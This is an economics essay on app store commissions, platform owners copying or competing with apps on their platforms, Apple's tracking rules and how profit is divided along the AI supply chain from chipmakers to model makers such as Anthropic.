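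However, the formula's answer depends on demand falling in a straight line as the price rises. If a 1 percent price increase instead lost the same percentage of customers at any starting price, a developer with running costs would pass on all of a change in commission. The tribunal's 50 percent figure lies between these possibilities and covers many kinds of app. For mobile games, which produce most of the commission, the true share passed on is probably lower.

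Some companies have charged more in their iPhone apps than on their websites. In 2015, Spotify's monthly subscription cost $12.99 through Apple and $9.99 on the web. The $3 difference was about three quarters of Apple's $3.90 commission. Like Epic's discount in 2020, this difference shows only that users can benefit when a developer has to compete for their choice of payment method.

Users are likely to receive a larger share of the savings when regulators let developers bypass a commission than when they cut it, provided the fee on links leaves room for a discount. A lower commission gives the developer more money from every sale even if prices stay the same, but a link to outside payment earns the developer more only if customers use it, and a discount is often the simplest way to get them to.

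### Rules and technology

In the United States, Apple's commission income fell while the iPhone, the App Store and Apple's payment system stayed essentially the same. The court had changed only the rules on what developers could tell customers and what Apple could charge when customers paid elsewhere. So at least some of the commission must have come from those rules rather than the quality of Apple's service.

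The remaining commission is also only partly payment for a better service. Some customers prefer Apple's system because it already has their card details and makes subscriptions easy to cancel, and developers may willingly pay for that convenience. Other customers use it because their favourite app doesn't link to another checkout, often for the reason Epic gave. A final decision on the fee would make these two groups easier to tell apart, because developers would know whether building their own checkout was worthwhile.

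Apple's European terms give another way to break down its commission. A developer who uses Apple's software tools but neither its store nor its payment system pays 5 percent, while one who uses all three pays 26 percent. At these prices, about four fifths of the standard commission is for distribution and payment, the two services that Apple's rules had protected from competition. The prices came out of negotiations with a regulator, and the tools might be priced higher or lower than 5 percent in a competitive market.

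The rules also depend on technology. Apple can keep rival stores off an iPhone because the phone will not run ordinary apps without Apple's approval. Mac users can install programs from the web, so Apple could not enforce the same commission on Mac software through a contract alone. Even in the EU, Apple checks every app from outside its store before an iPhone will install it.

Apple's profit on the phones themselves is much less vulnerable to the courts. A court can order Apple to permit links to outside payment pages, but it cannot easily make another company's phone as attractive to Apple's customers. Apple's gross profit on products was about $109 billion in the nine months to June 2026, roughly 60 times the annual commission it appears to have lost in the United States.

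## When Apple or Google competes with the apps on its platform

Apart from commission, app companies face the risk that Apple or Google may release a product that does the same job as theirs. In the early 2000s, Apple added the features of Watson, a search program from an outside developer, to Sherlock, its own search tool for Mac computers. Developers still call such a move "Sherlocking". Apple has since released its own iPhone apps for translating speech, measuring objects and tracking sleep, among many others.

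Platform-owner entry differs from self-preferencing, in which the owner favours its own product, for example by ranking it first in search results or giving it access to parts of the phone that rivals cannot use. An owner can do either without the other. It can also shift profit between companies by changing a rule, without launching a product, as Apple did when it restricted tracking in 2021.

According to Thompson's *Platform Power Is Underrated*, Apple rejected an early podcast app in 2008 because it duplicated a feature of iTunes, Apple's media program. Apple protected its own product by keeping a rival out of the App Store.

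### The commitment problem

A platform owner wants developers to invest in apps because apps help sell phones and may bring in commission. But once an app succeeds, the owner may earn more by copying it, and developers who expect this may not make the app. Economists call this a commitment problem because the owner would do better if it could commit in advance to not copying apps.

Suppose an app costs $200 to develop. If the platform owner doesn't copy it, customers spend $400 on the app, of which the owner takes $120 in commission and the developer keeps $280. If the owner copies it, customers spend $100 on the original, of which the owner takes $30 and the developer keeps $70. The owner also makes $150 from its copy, after development costs.

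| Outcome | Developer's profit | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes the app | $0 | $0 |
| Developer makes the app, owner stays out | $80 | $120 |
| Developer makes the app, owner copies it | −$130 | $180 |

Once the app exists, the owner gains $60 by copying it. The developer foresees this and doesn't make the app, so both get nothing, although both would have profited from an app the owner didn't copy. A promise not to copy would not help much, because the owner would gain by breaking it.

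In practice, owners copy only some apps. If the developer puts the chance of copying at q, its expected profit is

80(1 − q) − 130q = 80 − 210q,

which is positive only if q is below about 38 percent. Developers of risky apps can tolerate less, because an owner can wait to see which apps succeed and copy those. Zhu and Liu, in *Competing with Complementors*, found this pattern at Amazon, which was more likely to start selling a product itself if outside sellers had already done well with it. A developer whose one success has to pay for several failures loses the most when the owner copies only successes.

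A commission gives the platform owner less reason to copy an app, because the owner already earns money from the original. Without a commission, the owner in this example would gain $150 by copying instead of $60. Owners therefore have more reason to copy apps that pay them little or nothing, such as free utilities, than a game that pays them a 30 percent commission.

### What holds an owner back

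A platform owner cannot make everything itself. Annabelle Gawer and Rebecca Henderson (2007) studied this problem at Intel, which needed other companies to make products that would increase demand for its processors. Those companies feared that Intel would later compete with them. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer, Kude and colleagues, 2016) describes how Intel weighed its strong incentives to enter their markets against the risk of discouraging outside invention. Gawer and Henderson found that Intel used its own organisation to reassure these companies, for instance by assigning some staff to support them rather than to profit from their markets.

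An owner may also avoid copying apps to protect its reputation with developers. In the example, copying one app brings in an extra $60, but each later app that developers decide not to make costs the owner $120 in commission. Copying would therefore lose the owner money if it deterred developers from making even one later app, which would require them to notice the copying.

Thompson argues that developers go wherever the users are, however badly the platform's owner treats them. When Apple rejected the podcast app, the blogger John Gruber warned that such a policy would be a disaster for the platform. Apple began to allow podcast apps about a year later, but Thompson sees no sign that the iPhone suffered in the meantime. His argument fits the added-value reasoning about flashlight apps, since a developer who leaves in protest hurts the iPhone very little. But a full app store is weak evidence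 that copying doesn't deter developers, because we can't see the apps they decided not to make.

The law can also restrain a platform's owner. The European Union's Digital Markets Act prohibits the largest platforms from favouring their own products and from using private data about the companies on their platform to compete with them. A bill reintroduced in the US Congress in 2026 would restrict the use of data in a similar way. However, *Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) cites a model by Choi, Kim and Mukherjee in which a ban on using sellers' data can leave consumers worse off because the platform raises its fees.

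### What happened after Apple entered 22 markets

Leyden's working paper *Sherlocking* examines 22 markets that Apple entered between September 2016 and April 2021, far more cases than earlier research covered. In ten, Apple released a separate app that people could choose to install, such as Translate or Measure. In the other twelve, it added features to the iPhone's operating system, such as improvements to Notes or the camera, which every user received with an update.

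Leyden first had to decide which apps competed with each Apple product. The stores' own categories were too broad, since "Productivity" includes both password managers and document editors. He used a language model to turn the description of each app into a list of 384 numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in space. Apps with similar descriptions have arrows that point in similar directions. The similarity of two descriptions x and y is the cosine of the angle between their arrows,

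(x · y) / (|x| |y|),

which is 1 when they point the same way. Leyden counted an app as a competitor if its similarity to Apple's product was at least 0.6. The median app scored about 0.64 and none reached 0.90, so Apple was rarely offering a close copy of an existing app. Built-in features have no store page, and for these Leyden had an AI model write descriptions based on Apple's release notes.

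He then compared iPhone apps with similar apps on Google Play, for nine months before and nine months after each entry. The estimated effect is

(iPhone apps after − iPhone apps before) − (Android apps after − Android apps before).

If prices rose by 50 cents on the iPhone and 10 cents on Android, for example, the estimate would be 40 cents. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if Apple had stayed out. That assumption could fail if a developer who sells on both systems changes both versions of its app in response to Apple, but Leyden gets similar results when he includes only apps available on just one system.

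The estimates changed considerably during 2026, as Leyden's January draft, Leyden's February draft and the July version show.

| | January | February | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple entries | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| Separate apps / built-in features | 14 / 9 | 14 / 9 | 10 / 12 |
| Average price after built-in entry | +$1.17 | +$0.65 | +$0.59 |
| Average price after a separate app | +$0.15 | +$0.04 | +$0.05 |
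| Share of free apps after built-in entry | −16.5 points | −10.3 points | −7.6 points |
| Share of free apps after a separate app | −1.6 points | About 0 | About 0 |
| New competing apps | No clear change | −23% | −22% |

Leyden reclassified several entries between February and July. After January, he began comparing apps only with others in the same market and month, which roughly halved the estimated effect on prices. He also started counting any new app that had spent at least one day in a category's top 200, instead of only those that had been in the top 200 for a tenth of their time in the store. With the larger sample, he could detect a fall in new apps.

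Many markets showed no detectable reaction. In January, 68 percent of the estimates for individual markets and outcomes were too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero. In July, 75 percent of markets had no detectable change in price, and 86 percent had no detectable change in how often developers updated their apps.

### A problem with the price results

Leyden suggests that prices rise because Apple's free alternative attracts the people who care most about price. The remaining customers are more willing to pay, so developers who used to give their apps away start to charge. Similarly, the American newspapers most exposed to Craigslist's free classified advertisements raised their subscription prices.

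A simpler explanation is a fault in the price data. Apple entered the markets for note-taking apps, camera apps and developer tools in September 2017. In Leyden's July data, these markets contain no paid apps in the nine months before Apple's entry and mostly paid apps in the nine months after. Yet paid note-taking apps such as Notability had already been popular for years. The data also contain no paid apps at any point in the five markets that Apple entered in September 2016.

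These figures are what one would expect if the price records began in September 2017 and every earlier price appeared as zero. The market for animated emoji, which Apple entered that November, fits this explanation too. On average, 11 percent of its apps were paid in the nine months before Apple entered and 55 percent afterwards, about what would happen if only the last two of those nine months had real prices.

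A comparison with Android would not remove this error if paid apps were more common on the iPhone, because the apparent jump would be larger there. The error would also exaggerate the effect of built-in features, because four of the twelve built-in entries date from September or October 2017 and none of the separate apps do. Only two built-in entries, a walkie-talkie feature and an update to Apple Music, have all 18 months of their data after the suspected start date. In both markets the average price and the share of free apps stayed the same. We can therefore probably learn very little from the price results about how developers respond to Apple.

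The fall in new apps does not depend on prices and is more credible. The number of new competing apps fell by about 22 percent on average. The decline was statistically significant in 64 percent of markets, while 9 percent had a significant increase. Developers already in these markets were no more likely to leave, perhaps because it costs little to keep an app in the store. Some of the decline could come from new apps that developers released but that never reached the top 200, rather than from apps they decided not to make, though either would be bad for new competitors.

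Leyden has no data on revenue, downloads or advertising income, so he cannot measure lost profit. He uses the rate at which apps receive new ratings as a rough substitute for demand. On average, ratings accumulated slightly faster after Apple entered, but the estimated effect was negative for the apps most similar to Apple's. His figures for established apps include only those that survived all 18 months, and nine months may be too short to see whether developers later gave up.

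### The threat of entry and the surprise of Google Photos

Developers may react before a platform owner launches a competing product. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, studied how Android developers responded when Apple released a product on the iPhone that Google did not yet offer. They identified 31 Apple entries between 2007 and 2015. Google had entered the same markets in 84 percent of cases, usually after Apple, so Android developers could take an Apple launch as a sign that Google might follow.

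They studied three of these cases in detail: flashlights, podcasts and Guided Access, a feature that locks a phone to a single app. Compared with developers who faced no threat of competition from the platform owner, those who did updated the affected apps 5.1 percent less and raised the prices of those apps by 1.8 percent. They also updated their other apps about 4 percent more and released 3 to 10 percent more new ones. These results roughly match the commitment problem's prediction that developers will invest less where they expect the owner to compete and try to earn what they can in the meantime.

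The drop in investment does not always harm society. There were already many nearly identical flashlight apps, and Wen and Zhu point out that the threat may have reduced wasteful duplication. Developers with popular apps increased innovation on the threatened apps by 7.8 percent, while other developers reduced it. Wen and Zhu had predicted this increase, reasoning that a popular app can compete with the platform owner or attract an offer to buy it.

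Google's entry into photography had a more encouraging result. In May 2015 Google released Photos, a free app for storing, organising and editing pictures, without announcing it in advance. It had 100 million monthly users within five months. The published version of *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer and colleagues, 2018) concludes that Photos drew attention to photography apps in general and increased demand for competing ones. It reports that affected apps became 9.6 percent more likely to receive a major update than similar unaffected apps. The effect was strongest among larger developers with a wider range of products.

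One possible reason these studies disagree is that Google Photos took developers by surprise, while Wen and Zhu chose cases in which developers had been warned. Developers who did not expect Google to enter had no reason to cut back beforehand. Foerderer and colleagues write that Google had largely avoided entering app markets before Photos. This seems to contradict Wen and Zhu's figure of 84 percent, but Foerderer and colleagues exclude apps for services that Google had already offered outside Android, such as email and search.

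The products were also different. An outside flashlight app adds almost no value once the phone has a flashlight built in, but someone who stores pictures in Google Photos may still want an app with better filters. This fits Leyden's finding that the apps most similar to Apple's product did worst.

The studies also measured different things. A developer can release more updates because demand has grown or because a strong competitor has forced it to work harder, and profit falls in the second case. Foerderer and colleagues found more support for growing demand, but their early draft covers only three months before and after the launch, too short a period to show whether the extra demand lasted.

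The effect also depends partly on whether a developer sells on other platforms. *Competing with the platform* (Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi, 2024) found that when Apple released its Files app in 2017, developers who sold only on the iPhone put more effort into their competing apps, while those who also sold on Android moved effort there instead. Selling on both systems gave developers this option, but little power over Apple's commission.

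### Apple's tracking rules

In April 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refused, the app could not read the phone's advertising identifier, a code that companies used to recognise the same phone in different apps. Before the change, if someone saw an advertisement for shoes on Instagram and then bought them in a retailer's app, Meta could use the code to link the two events. Meta used these links to show advertisers which advertisements worked and to find other people who were likely to buy. Many users refused, which made both tasks harder.

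Meta told investors in February 2022 that the changes would reduce its revenue that year by about $10 billion, or roughly 8 percent of its 2021 revenue of $118 billion. Most of that would have been profit, because showing an advertisement costs the same even when it sells for less. Meta had campaigned against the rules and had a reason to blame Apple for slow growth, so its estimate may be too high. Even half that amount would be well over twice the $1.8 billion a year that Apple appears to have lost from free payment links in the United States.

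Meta's operating profit fell from $46.8 billion in 2021 to $28.9 billion in 2022. The tracking rules caused only part of this drop, since Meta's costs also rose by more than $16 billion that year. Meta later rebuilt much of its targeting with methods that relied less on tracking individuals, and by 2024 its profit was far above the 2021 level.

Smaller companies had fewer ways to adapt. Guy Aridor and colleagues studied online retailers and found that Meta ads meant to produce purchases became much less effective. Retailers that had relied heavily on Meta lost revenue compared with those that had not. Apple's rule affected these retailers through Meta, even though some of them did not have an app.

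Apple did not receive most of what Meta lost, but it sells ads in App Store search results, which do not need to track people across other companies' apps. Branch, which measures app advertising, estimated in 2021 that the share of ad-driven iPhone app downloads that came from Apple's ads had risen from 17 to 58 percent in a year. App makers that replaced advertising with in-app purchases would also have started to owe Apple commission. In March 2025, France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million for applying the rules in a way that the authority found unnecessarily burdensome for other companies and especially harmful to small ones.

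The rules protected people's privacy, and many users wanted that protection. A rule that serves users can also move profit towards the company that wrote it, which makes such changes harder to regulate than a commission.

### How much profit entry took

No study has measured the total profit that app companies lost to Apple's and Google's own products, but it was probably a small share of what they earned. None of the 22 markets in Leyden's study was in games, which produced about 70 percent of App Store revenue, or in shopping, ride hailing or social networking. Apple mostly entered markets for utilities, where many apps were free and few companies earned much. But a company with only one product could still lose its whole business to a free feature from Apple or Google.

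Even in a large market, Apple's entry did not always succeed. It launched Apple Music in 2015 at $9.99 a month, $3 less than Spotify was charging through the App Store. Apple had helped create that gap by raising Spotify's costs. But Spotify could charge $9.99 on its own website, and it also served people on many non-Apple devices. It remained the larger service and made its first full-year net profit in 2024.

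The threat of entry probably affected more companies than entry itself. Android developers changed their plans when Apple released something on its own system, and fewer new competitors appeared in most of the markets Apple entered. Part of the harm is that some apps were never made, and that loss doesn't appear in any company's accounts.

The largest single loss with a dollar figure came from a change in Apple's rules. Apple had no social network that could replace Facebook or Instagram, and building one would have been expensive and might have failed. But it could reduce Meta's income by cutting off data that Meta's advertising business needed from the phones Apple controlled.

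## Who earns what in the AI supply chain

Apple designed the iPhone, wrote its operating system, ran its only app store and bought most of its parts from suppliers that had rivals. No single company holds all these positions in AI. When a law firm pays for a contract-drafting program, its money may pass through a software company, a model maker, a cloud company that rents out computers, a chip designer, and the factories that make chips and memory. In late 2026, far more of the profit was going to the chip designer than to the model maker. The smartphone comparison suggests that the model maker should get most of it, because the software company depends on the model maker much as app developers depended on Apple.

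### From the chip factory to the application

Nvidia designs most of the processors that train and run large AI models. TSMC, which also makes Apple's processors, manufactures them, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that sits beside them. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install the processors in data centres and rent out computing capacity, or compute. Model makers use compute to train new models and to answer customers' requests. Application companies buy tokens from the model makers and sell a finished product.

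For the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent and its net income $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) gives operating income as $77.5 billion, which makes the operating margin 67 percent. The App Store's margin was somewhat higher, but the store was a small part of Apple's business. In one quarter, Nvidia earned about half as much as Apple did in its whole 2026 fiscal year.

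Nvidia's suppliers are also very profitable. In 2025 TSMC had an operating margin of about 51 percent and SK Hynix about 49 percent. Both sell to other industries too, but AI drove much of their growth.

Cloud companies' earnings from AI are harder to determine. Amazon's cloud business had an operating margin of about 35 percent in 2025 and Google's about 24 percent, but these averages include older services such as storage and databases. Renting out AI processors can be much less profitable. The Information, a technology news site, reported in October 2025 that Oracle had a gross margin of only 14 percent on rentals of Nvidia processors in a recent quarter. Oracle told investors that month to expect 30 to 40 percent on large AI contracts. SpaceX, which rents capacity to Anthropic, made its first profit as a public company in 2026, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) credits its AI business.

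Most model makers keep their accounts private, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its accounts before selling shares in November 2026. Information about OpenAI is older and less reliable. In May 2026, TensorFeed described OpenAI's operating margin as deeply negative and put its infrastructure commitments at about $1.15 trillion.

| Layer | Company | Revenue | Operating margin | Period |
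|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | About $122 billion | 51% | 2025 |
| Memory | SK Hynix | About $68 billion | 49% | 2025 |
| Chip design | Nvidia | $115.8 billion | 67% | Quarter to October 2026 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon Web Services | About $129 billion | 35% | 2025 |
| Cloud computing | Google Cloud | About $59 billion | 24% | 2025 |
| Models | Anthropic | $17.0 billion | −3% | Quarter to September 2026 |
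| Models | OpenAI | About $13 billion | Heavy loss | 2025 |
| Applications | Cursor | Over $1 billion a year | Not published | November 2025 |

Nvidia's profits are comparable to Apple's, but it lacks Apple's control over other companies' sales. It sells a processor once and collects nothing more if the buyer's customers do well. It also depends on a few very large buyers: the biggest data-centre operators accounted for $60.1 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue in the third quarter of fiscal 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Several of these operators, including Google and Amazon, design their own AI chips, so they can respond to high prices by making a substitute, which iPhone owners could not do.

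Nvidia has something like a platform in CUDA, the software that engineers use to program its processors. Many engineers have spent years writing code for it, which is the kind of specific investment that Hagiu and Wright require of a platform's users. But an application company that calls a model through an API makes no such investment and may not know whose chips run the model.

At several layers of the AI supply chain, therefore, a few firms control something nearly every downstream firm needs. A model maker may be hard to replace, but so are Nvidia and TSMC, and they all have to share what the final customer pays. Apple faced strong suppliers too, TSMC above all, but it sold its phones for far more than the parts cost.

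### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic updated its share prospectus on 2 November 2026 to include results for July to September. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the revenue and operating results. The third-quarter compute figure comes from *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, and the second-quarter figure comes from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

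| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | About $5.6 billion | $9.86 billion |
| All other operating expenses | About $5.0 billion | $7.66 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $0.97 billion profit | $0.57 billion loss |

Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the two quarters and compute expense by about $4.3 billion, so the increase in compute expense equaled roughly 80 cents of each additional dollar of revenue. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

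Excluding those charges and the cost of paying employees in shares, Anthropic's operating margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent in the second quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). This adjusted margin is useful for comparing quarters, but shares given to employees are a real cost to the other shareholders. Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion mostly reflects a rise in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares, so it is a poor measure of how the business performed.

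Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, about $8.3 billion, though none provided more than 10 percent. Apple depends far less on most of its app developers. It could do without *Fortnite*, but Anthropic would feel the loss of any customer that spends more than a billion dollars in nine months. Anthropic's dependence on large customers seems to be falling. The top five provided 21 percent of revenue in the third quarter, while in 2025 just two customers had provided 12 percent each, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026).

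Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers far more than it is due to receive under customer contracts. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Roughly half of this is due before 2031 and almost all the rest by 2045. Customers have contracted for $13.8 billion of future services, so Anthropic has about $65 of commitments for each dollar of contracted revenue.

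That ratio exaggerates the danger, because most customers pay for what they use without committing in advance. Anthropic may also never owe some of the money. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the commitments carry termination rights or depend on conditions such as a partner obtaining finance.

Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, while four quarters at the third quarter's level would bring in $67.8 billion. Some of the money will buy equipment, and accountants spread that cost over several years. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit. Even so, it needs rapid growth to pay for capacity it has already ordered, whereas Apple never had to risk this much money to collect its commission.

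### Why revenue divided by compute is not a gross margin

Anthropic publishes a ratio that it calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by compute and infrastructure expense. The ratio was about 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025, 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 in the third. It is tempting to convert it into a gross margin by calculating

1 − 1/1.72 = 42 percent.

The 42 percent is what remains of Anthropic's revenue after subtracting all compute expense, including training and research for future models. A gross margin subtracts only the cost of supplying what customers bought.

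The difference is large. Total compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at only $2.4 billion. Depending on which costs we subtract, the same $16.3 billion of revenue gives three very different margins:

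| Costs subtracted, first half of 2026 | Amount | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $2.4 billion | 85% |
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.9 billion | 45% |
| All operating expenses | $17.0 billion | −4% |

The top row matches the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. PitchBook (2026) used compute data to infer a second-quarter gross margin of about 44 percent, which is close to the middle row.

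The $2.4 billion figure may be wrong, because Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research compute, which is more than Anthropic's entire compute expense for the period. The $9.7 billion may include researchers' pay, in which case the $2.4 billion could still be right.

If this is right, Anthropic's gross margin has risen quickly. Kahn reports that the cost of serving customers rose 135 percent in a year, which implies that it was about $1 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue in that half was $1.16 billion, so the gross margin was about 12 percent. *OpenAI vs Anthropic*, a June 2026 comparison by aiafterhours, gives gross margins of 40 percent for Anthropic and 33 percent for OpenAI. If Anthropic's figure describes 2025 as a whole, it would fit between the company's margins for the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

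An 85 percent margin on serving customers would mean that Anthropic can charge well above the cost of answering a request, but it would keep less than 85 cents of each dollar because it has to train new models as old ones go out of date. If it stopped, it would save billions of dollars, but customers would soon move to rivals with better models. Drug companies are in a similar position, since a pill may cost pennies to make after years of expensive trials. Apple also spends heavily on new phones and software, but the App Store's operating margin was over 75 percent even after the court counted a share of those costs against it.

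### Charging a percentage and charging by the token

Apple's commission cost little to collect and grew with the developer's sales. A metered charge costs more to collect and grows less as the developer's sales rise.

The earlier app sells q = 100 − 10p copies at price p. If its $2 cost per copy is for tokens, the developer again charges $6, sells 40 copies and keeps $160, and the model maker receives $80. If computing costs the model maker $1 per copy, it keeps $40 of that. By comparison, the app store's 30 percent commission on the version with no running costs was $75, of which about $56 would be profit at the margin found in the Epic trial.

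Now suppose customers value the app twice as much, so that it sells q = 100 − 5p copies at price p. If each copy uses $2 of tokens, the developer charges $11 and sells 45 copies. If the developer instead pays a commission and has no running costs, it charges $10 and sells 50.

| | Customers pay up to $10 | Customers pay up to $20 |
|---|---|---|
| App store receives, 30% commission | $75 | $150 |
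| Developer keeps after commission | $175 | $350 |
| Model maker keeps after computing costs | $40 | $45 |
| Developer keeps after paying for tokens | $160 | $405 |

When the app doubles in value, the store's income also doubles, but the model maker earns only $5 more. The developer buys tokens for five more copies at the same price per token, so it keeps almost all the additional profit. This is the main reason to doubt that model makers can charge in proportion to their customers' success.

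The $40 depends on the assumed computing cost. If serving customers costs 15 percent of revenue, as Kahn's figures imply, the model maker keeps $68 of its $80, which is $7 less than the $75 commission. It still has to pay for training out of that $68, and its income hardly rises when the app becomes more valuable.

The $40 also depends on competition. A model maker with no rivals would not stop at $2. If w is the token price per copy, the developer charges (10 + w)/2 and sells 50 − 5w copies, so the model maker's profit is

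(w − 1)(50 − 5w).

The model maker earns the most when it charges w = $5.50 for tokens, which gives it about $101 and the developer $51. A metered charge can therefore bring in more than a 30 percent commission when customers have no alternative. But it does more damage, because the developer treats every token as a cost and raises its price to $7.75. Together they earn $152, compared with $200 when tokens cost $2.

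A commission can earn the model maker as much as a markup on tokens while raising the app's price less. Suppose the model maker sold tokens at their cost of $1 per copy of the app and took 30 percent of the app's sales. It would receive about $73, the app would cost $5.71, and the developer would keep $129. To earn the same $73 from tokens alone, the model maker would have to charge about $3.14 per copy. The app's price would rise to $6.57 and the developer would keep $118. So both companies and their customers could gain if the model maker took a share of sales. But a model maker selling through an API usually can't see those sales, let alone process the payments.

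Model makers have partial substitutes for a commission. They can charge more for better models, so that customers with more valuable work choose to pay more. According to Sacra, Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for its Sonnet 5.5 model, and five times as much for Fable 5.1. Customers that use AI successfully also tend to use more of it. Anthropic's existing customers together paid it about nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

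Anthropic offers companies lower token prices if they commit to a minimum spend over several years, so the most successful buyers may pay less per token. From the second quarter of 2026 to the third, contractual discounts and cheaper new models reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, or 5 percent of second-quarter sales. Higher usage easily made up for the lower prices, but it did not give Anthropic a larger share of what its customers earned.

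### Companies that buy tokens and sell subscriptions

Application companies pay for each token but have often charged their own customers a fixed monthly fee, so they can lose money on heavy users. Suppose a coding assistant costs $20 a month, and nine out of ten subscribers use $8 of tokens while the tenth uses $150. The average cost is $22.20 per subscriber, so the company loses money overall even though it profits from nine of the ten.

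Mobile games depend on their heaviest spenders, and an extra hour of play costs the game company almost nothing. But an AI app company may have to pay the model maker a large amount for each extra hour of use.

Early coding assistants struggled to cover these costs. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that GitHub Copilot, which then cost $10 a month, was losing more than $20 a month on the average user. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that Windsurf, a rival, had spent much more to supply its product than customers paid for it. Most such companies were private and the reports relied on unnamed sources, so the reports are better evidence that the losses occurred than of how large they were.

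Cursor, a popular program for writing software with AI, announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. That figure does not subtract what Cursor pays for models, so it does not measure profit. In June 2025 Cursor had shifted part of its metered model costs to customers by replacing a fixed number of monthly requests with an allowance priced at the model makers' own rates. Some users ran up unexpected charges, and the company apologised and offered refunds.

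程 reports that some investors guess Cursor and GitHub Copilot were the two customers that each provided 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. Neither Anthropic nor the two companies had confirmed this. If the guess is correct, even the most successful application companies paid a large part of their income to a single supplier.

Some application companies have wider margins. In the example above, tokens cost the developer a third of its revenue when customers will pay up to $10, but 18 percent when they will pay up to $20. A program that reviews an important contract may use a few dollars of tokens to replace hours of a lawyer's time. A coding assistant can use far more on a routine task because it reads many files, runs tests and tries again. Application companies can also cut costs by using cheaper models, including ones they build on open-weight models, as Cursor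 has done.

### The forecast of an oligopoly

Azoulay and colleagues expected a few established companies to dominate foundation models because they control assets that newcomers need. They were responding to the claim, in a leaked Google memo from May 2023, that neither Google nor OpenAI had lasting protection against open-source developers. They accept that rivals can learn the technology, but point out that Google and Amazon dominated even though competitors understood the technology behind Google's search engine and Amazon's shop.

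The argument about compute has held up well. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter, which few companies could match. It could do so because investors had provided very large sums, including $65 billion in May 2026. A new company with a clever idea but no such capital would struggle to train a leading model, so the number of frontier model makers is likely to stay small.

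The forecast was less accurate about who would be shut out. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and owned no large data centres, but it avoided being confined to the application layer by renting computing capacity. Google has agreed to host at least $121.3 billion of Anthropic's computing while selling its own Gemini models to the same customers. Amazon and Microsoft also supply Anthropic, and Anthropic is leasing Google-designed chips through Broadcom. Each cloud company has less reason to refuse a rival's business if another cloud company will accept it.

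Some of these suppliers will also share in Anthropic's success as investors. 程 observes that Anthropic's investors, suppliers, distributors and competitors are largely the same companies. Google gains when Anthropic rents its computers, and because it owns shares in Anthropic, it also gains if Anthropic becomes profitable. The line between established firms and newcomers is therefore less clear than in the phone industry, where Apple did not own large stakes in the leading app companies.

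Even if a forecast of oligopoly is correct, we can't infer from it who will make the profit. Three companies can supply an entire market and still undercut one another, especially if each has already paid for capacity that would otherwise stand idle. Anthropic operates in a concentrated industry, but its results so far show high costs and little operating profit. Azoulay and colleagues also warn that concentrated control of models could discourage invention by the companies that use them. This is the vertical externality from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, and it is more serious if the token price rises towards the example's $5.50 than if competition keeps it near $2.

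Nvidia may have a stronger reason to support open-weight models than Meta, which Azoulay and colleagues saw as a possible check on the oligopoly. Nvidia sells processors to nearly every model maker, so it benefits when there are many of them and when people use cheap models heavily. It also has more to lose than most companies if one or two customers come to control the whole model layer. In November 2026 it announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main site for distributing open-weight models, though it may have had other reasons for the purchase.

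### A phone supply chain in reverse

Apple kept 58.5 percent of the iPhone 4's sale price as gross profit, and its many suppliers divided much smaller amounts. Like Apple, Anthropic is close to the customer in much of its business, but it passed most of its revenue on to suppliers in the third quarter of 2026, spending 58 percent on compute and infrastructure. The two percentages measure different things, since Apple's is a profit margin on one product and Anthropic's is a cost as a share of company revenue.

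A rough calculation shows where that money might end up. Suppose customers pay Anthropic $100, and it spends $58 of this on compute from a cloud company that makes a 20 percent operating margin and spends 60 percent of its revenue on Nvidia equipment. The cloud company would make about $12 and Nvidia, at its current margin, about $23. Nvidia's costs on those sales would be roughly $9, and if all of that went to TSMC and the memory makers at a 50 percent margin, they would make another $4 or $5. Anthropic, at its third-quarter margin, would lose $3.

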